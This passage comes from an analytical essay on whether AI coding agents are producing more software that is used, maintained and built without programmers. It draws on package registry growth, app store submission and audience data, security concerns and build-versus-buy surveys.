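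In April they added an update. More than 25,000 new packages had appeared in March, nearly twice as many as a year before. One month could be another spike, so the longer series that Malo and colleagues compiled to autumn 2026 is more informative. It gives the average yearly growth in new packages for three periods:

| Collection | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | Since February 2025 |
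|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

In Python, the arrival of agents coincided with a return to roughly the old rate of growth, and only Rust grew faster than it had before. The acceleration remained in both languages after Malo and colleagues filtered out packages that looked abandoned from the start, for example by requiring a second release within 90 days on PyPI. It also remained when they moved the assumed arrival of agents by up to six months in either direction, although the best-fitting date differed between collections.

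Gallagher and Dimmendaal also looked at maintenance, using the 15,000 Python packages with the most downloads in December 2025. The typical package created in 2014 had 6 releases in its first year, compared with 10 for one created in 2019 and 13 for one created after ChatGPT's release. Most of that increase came before AI could write much code, and may be due to tools that automate testing and release. Packages get fewer updates as they age, just as they did before AI.

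The one large change was among popular packages about AI. Their first-year releases rose to between 21 and 26, while other popular packages stayed at about 10. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, but they also have far more funding, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal could not separate the two explanations.

Package counts are weak evidence of autonomy because programmers use packages and presumably make most of them. A dentist who has built a working reminder app has no reason to publish part of it for others to build on.

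### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues followed their GitHub study with data from four marketplaces to find out whether the extra software reached users. They recorded when each product first appeared and how much use it got in its first three months. Repeated snapshots of each store let them include apps that later disappeared. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

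| Marketplace | New products a month | Share with almost no audience during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| App Store | From 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 in 2026 | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | From 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026 | Rose from 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | No acceleration | Not measured |

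"Almost no audience" means fewer than 10 ratings in the App Store, fewer than 100 downloads on Google Play, or fewer than 10 downloads in the Chrome store. Only a small fraction of users rate an app, so an iPhone app with 9 ratings may have hundreds of users. The last column can therefore be used to compare trends between stores, but not levels.

Total early use did not rise with the number of products. New iPhone apps received about as many ratings in 2025 as in 2024, and new Android apps about as many downloads. Early downloads of new Chrome extensions fell quickly, though they had been falling before agents arrived. Only about one new app in ten got meaningful attention, according to figures from the analytics firm AppMagic reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through*.

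Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are not reaching people in meaningful numbers. They also reject the idea that users are switching to new apps that suit them better, because those apps would then gain at least a modest audience. That second conclusion seems too strong, because the number of new apps with an audience can grow even as their share falls. Sensor Tower's counts imply about 128,000 new iPhone apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 235,800 a year later. If 21% of the first group and 14% of the second reached 10 ratings, the number with an audience rose from about 27,000 to 33,000. This estimate mixes two data sources, but it shows that several thousand more apps a quarter could be gaining some users while most new apps gain none.

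One of the two main explanations for the flat total is poor quality. AI has made it easy to produce an app that a store will accept, but the maker still has to test it, polish it and learn what users want. Easier production may also draw in people with weaker ideas or no plan to work on the app after its release.

The other is that people have trouble finding new apps. Total App Store downloads grew by only 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion, while the number of new apps doubled. If new apps as a group kept the same share of downloads, the average new app would get about half as many as before, even if it were just as good. Discovery also takes time, and Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data from the agent period.

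Apple could distinguish between these explanations by featuring a random selection of apps, some released in 2024 and some in 2026, and recording how many people still used each one a month after installing it. If people kept the newer apps as often as the older ones, quality would not be the main problem.

So far, the evidence on quality is mostly impressions. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) says the mix of apps developers pitch to the site has hardly got worse, despite a surge in pitches since late 2025. As MacStories partly acknowledges, people who write to a journalist about their app have probably put more work into it than most developers have.

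Some apps with few users may do exactly what their makers wanted. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, describes many new apps as "stuff that somebody might use once". An app that a dentist builds for her 300 patients may never get 10 ratings, but if it works, it is better evidence that AI can build software on its own than a hit game from a studio full of engineers.

### Payment and upkeep

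People are spending more on apps, but the money doesn't seem to be going to the newcomers. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that revenue from non-game apps rose 14.6% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion. Generative AI apps were the main source of growth, so much of the increase may be subscriptions to chatbots from large companies.

Individual makers tend to earn far less. The Star describes Marco Pérez of Chicago, who spent five weeks building a prototype of a news app with AI and two more weeks getting it ready for the App Store. The app has made about $500 in profit from 1,300 downloads. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and has earned about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads.

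Low revenue doesn't always mean an app is useless. Eric Seufert, a mobile advertising analyst, points out in the same article that AI-built apps may carry advertisements because in-app purchases are more complicated to set up. Counts of paid products would then miss apps whose makers couldn't manage the payment system, and that difficulty is a small sign that building an app with AI still takes some skill.

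There is less data on upkeep. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), from a company that makes iPhone and Mac apps, covers 178,637 apps that appeared in the App Store's top charts in October and early November. Of these apps, 20.3% had gone at least a year without an update, and 9.8% more than three years. Since they still made the charts, an app can keep its users for years without an update, and the date of its last update is a poor test of whether it still works.

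It is also too early to know how well the many apps released in 2026 will last, since even those from January won't be a year old until January 2027. The fall in updates to solo founders' products on Product Hunt is an early warning at most, because it leaves out updates that founders don't announce there. A better test would be to open each app on a current phone a year after its release, try its main function, and ask the maker what had broken since and who had fixed it.

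### Security

Security flaws are the faults non-programmers are least likely to notice. A booking app can pass every test its owner thinks of and still show patients' phone numbers to anyone who guesses the right web address. An app store reviewer who taps through the app may also miss the problem, because it is on a separate server. The tests of Google's app builder showed that the agent's own assurances can't replace a check.

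*The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) describes two engineers who built the core of OpenClaw, a very popular AI agent, and who now fear that such tools are producing bad and even dangerous code. TechSpot (2026) mentions press reports that many new apps in the App Store handle private data badly or don't do what they advertise. Neither article gives a rate of flaws or separates apps by whether the maker could program. Professionals release insecure software too, so examples of insecure apps can't show how much programming skill would have helped.

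With the makers' consent, researchers could measure the difference by running the same security tests on apps of the same kind from programmers and non-programmers, then counting the serious flaws in each group. They would report the flaws privately to the makers and record how long each repair took. Fixing a flaw that someone else has described is a realistic test of maintenance. An agent might do it easily once its owner knows what to ask for, and non-programmers would then mainly need a cheap way to find flaws.

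The results should also account for what each app stores, because a flaw that hardly matters in a stopwatch could expose thousands of people's data in a clinic's booking system.

### Software that no store counts

Much of the software that AI makes possible never reaches a store. Some of it is free code that competes with commercial products. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Adobe Photoshop, Notion and the screen recorder Loom. Their broad search found 1,211 candidates. Of these, 575 passed an automated check that they did the same main job as the commercial product, were still active and had at least 20 stars on GitHub.

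The figure of 575 is an upper bound, because the check relied partly on keywords. A stricter search, for projects that name the commercial product and have at least 50 stars, found only 45. And 384 of the 575 existed before coding agents arrived in February 2025. The 191 newer projects show more signs of AI, since 47% of them contain instruction files for agents, compared with 11% of the older ones.

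Simple tools gained the most new competitors relative to the number they had before. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, another screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, which edits PDF files. People seem to be building replacements first for tools whose job is narrow and easy to check.

The most striking case is Craft, a set of 12 programs that imitate products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Its makers started all of them within about a week in autumn 2026. After 12 days of public work, the set contained over 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of its commits credited an AI as co-author. People have downloaded its files more than 4 million times, though that total includes automatic updates. In the project's plans, the makers describe nine of the programs as early test versions and three as less finished, and rate the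 typical one as half ready for real work. Craft has been released and widely downloaded, but nobody can yet say whether it will be maintained. More than 870 outside authors have proposed changes to it, so it doesn't show what AI can do without programmers.

Few of the alternatives have taken many users from the commercial products. Among people who install Mac software through Homebrew, a tool popular with programmers, the Notion alternative AppFlowy has 2.4% as many installs as Notion. Bruno, which competes with the developer tool Postman, has 54% as many installs as Postman, but it is older than ChatGPT.

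Companies can also build private tools instead of buying software. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organisations in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

"At least one" is a low bar for an organisation that buys a lot of software. If each organisation considered 20 purchases and had a 1.9% chance of turning down each one for this reason, about 32% would turn down at least one. The survey didn't measure how much money was involved, whether the tools worked, or whether anyone still uses them. The survey is good evidence that agents now affect some purchases, but the organisation's own engineers may well be building the replacements.

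Other data show little shift from buying software to building it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed developers who build software for their own employers. Only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor, while 77.3% said they built small scripts. In the US national accounts, software that firms build for themselves fell from 14% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. But government statisticians value that software by what firms pay their developers, so a tool built by an accountant adds nothing to the figure.

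Malo and colleagues set out the costs that determine whether it makes sense to build software rather than buy it. A buyer pays the subscription, plus the costs of connecting the product to other systems, administering it and being tied to the vendor. A builder pays for construction, checking, data migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. AI has sharply reduced the cost of construction, but may have reduced the builder's other costs much less.

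Suppose a dental practice pays $40 a month for a reminder service, or $1,440 over three years. Building and hosting a replacement for the same period might cost $830: $50 for agent use, 10 hours of the manager's time at $60 an hour, and $5 a month for hosting. If the tool also needs an hour of the manager's time every month, the total rises to $2,990, about twice the subscription price. Even if building the tool cost nothing, the total would be $2,340, or $900 more than the subscription. How often such tools need repair, and whether the manager can get an agent to do it, therefore matters far more than the cost of building them.

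The product team at Lucid, which sells diagramming software, looked at commercial tools for researching customers and decided to build its own. According to the company's account, which Malo and colleagues summarise, the team then had to deal with running costs, code review, security work and doubts about who would maintain the tool.

### Who made the new apps

Press coverage often credits the boom in apps to people who can't program. TechSpot, drawing on Sensor Tower's numbers and the New York Times report, says the boom comes mainly from people with little or no coding experience, whereas the earlier one came from "actual developers". But the Times report doesn't break down app makers by coding experience, and its main example, Pérez, is a software engineer who had never made a phone app before.

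Sensor Tower's counts can't supply the breakdown because they don't show how anyone coded the new apps, as AppleInsider's *Vibe coding significantly boosted App Store review submissions in 2025* notes. A Sensor Tower analyst inferred the link with AI from the timing. According to MacStories, experienced developers are releasing new apps more often, and more people than ever are releasing their first. Stores could help by publishing how many new apps come from first-time accounts, but that number would also include developers like Pérez.

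The timing is still fairly good evidence that AI caused much of the rise, whoever used it. Appfigures suggests two other causes: small developers have learned to find users through TikTok, and subscriptions have made apps more profitable. These could lead more people to publish apps on the App Store, but they would do little to increase the number of free Rust packages, which also multiplied once agents arrived. Demand for apps about AI could also have contributed, but Obelisk Club found that only 9.8% of charting apps mention AI in their name or the start of their description.

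The App Store also boomed without AI in 2016, when people released between 890,000 and a million new apps. Nearly all of these must have involved programmers or older app-building tools. A return to that level doesn't by itself show that programmers have become less necessary, because the number of new apps depends on how many people think an app is worth making as well as on how hard it is to make.

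Copies and spam can inflate the count further. TechSpot reports complaints about AI-generated clones of established apps. One person with an agent could release 20 near-identical puzzle games under different names, which would add 20 to the count but little new software. Counting makers instead of apps would remove much of this inflation, though some people use several accounts.

Google removes far more apps than the other stores do, which makes its numbers hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues show only a modest recovery on Google Play. But Appfigures found that releases across Apple's and Google's stores were up 104% in part of April 2026, while iPhone apps alone were up 89%, so Google Play releases must have more than doubled. Some of the disagreement could come from a change in how Google cleans up its store, or from differences in how the researchers count removed apps.

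Particle.news' *App Store Submissions Jump 84% as Apple Cracks Down* says that Apple has removed or blocked several app-building apps, including Replit's, under a rule that bars apps from running new code after review. People can still use these products on a computer. Slow reviews could also temporarily lower the count. One developer complained in March of waiting about a month, but Apple says it handles 90% of submissions within 48 hours. Delays of a few days have little effect on a trend that runs over several quarters.

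### Used, maintained and made without a programmer

A better measure would count products that meet three conditions: nobody who worked on them could program, people other than the maker use them, and they still work a year after release. Researchers have to check all three for the same product. If half of new apps came from non-programmers and half still worked a year after release, anywhere from none to half of the apps could meet both conditions.

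Public data would make this easier than it sounds. Researchers could pick 10,000 new iPhone apps at random and check their ratings after three months. About 1,400 would have at least 10 ratings, if the 2025 pattern still holds. A year after release, researchers would test whether each of those still worked and, if it did, contact its maker. To use invented numbers, suppose that 700 still worked and that 140 of those had never involved a programmer. That would be 1.4% of all new apps, or about 7,800 of the 560,000 from the first half of 2026. A real figure of that size would be strong evidence of autonomy, even though it would be a small fraction of the headline count.

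The makers would take a short coding test and list anyone who had helped them, including friends and freelancers. Researchers should give more weight to complex products that many people depend on. Otherwise, a thousand unit converters would count for more than one reliable booking system. Repeating the study each year with the same coding test would show whether non-programmers were building more complex software.

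Ratings would miss private tools, so those need a survey, which could start from McKinsey's question. Organisations that decided to build instead of buying would report who built the replacement, whether that person could program, and whether the tool was still in use a year later. An organisation that gave up after six months and bought the product would count as having failed to maintain its tool, although it would still be part of the 32%.
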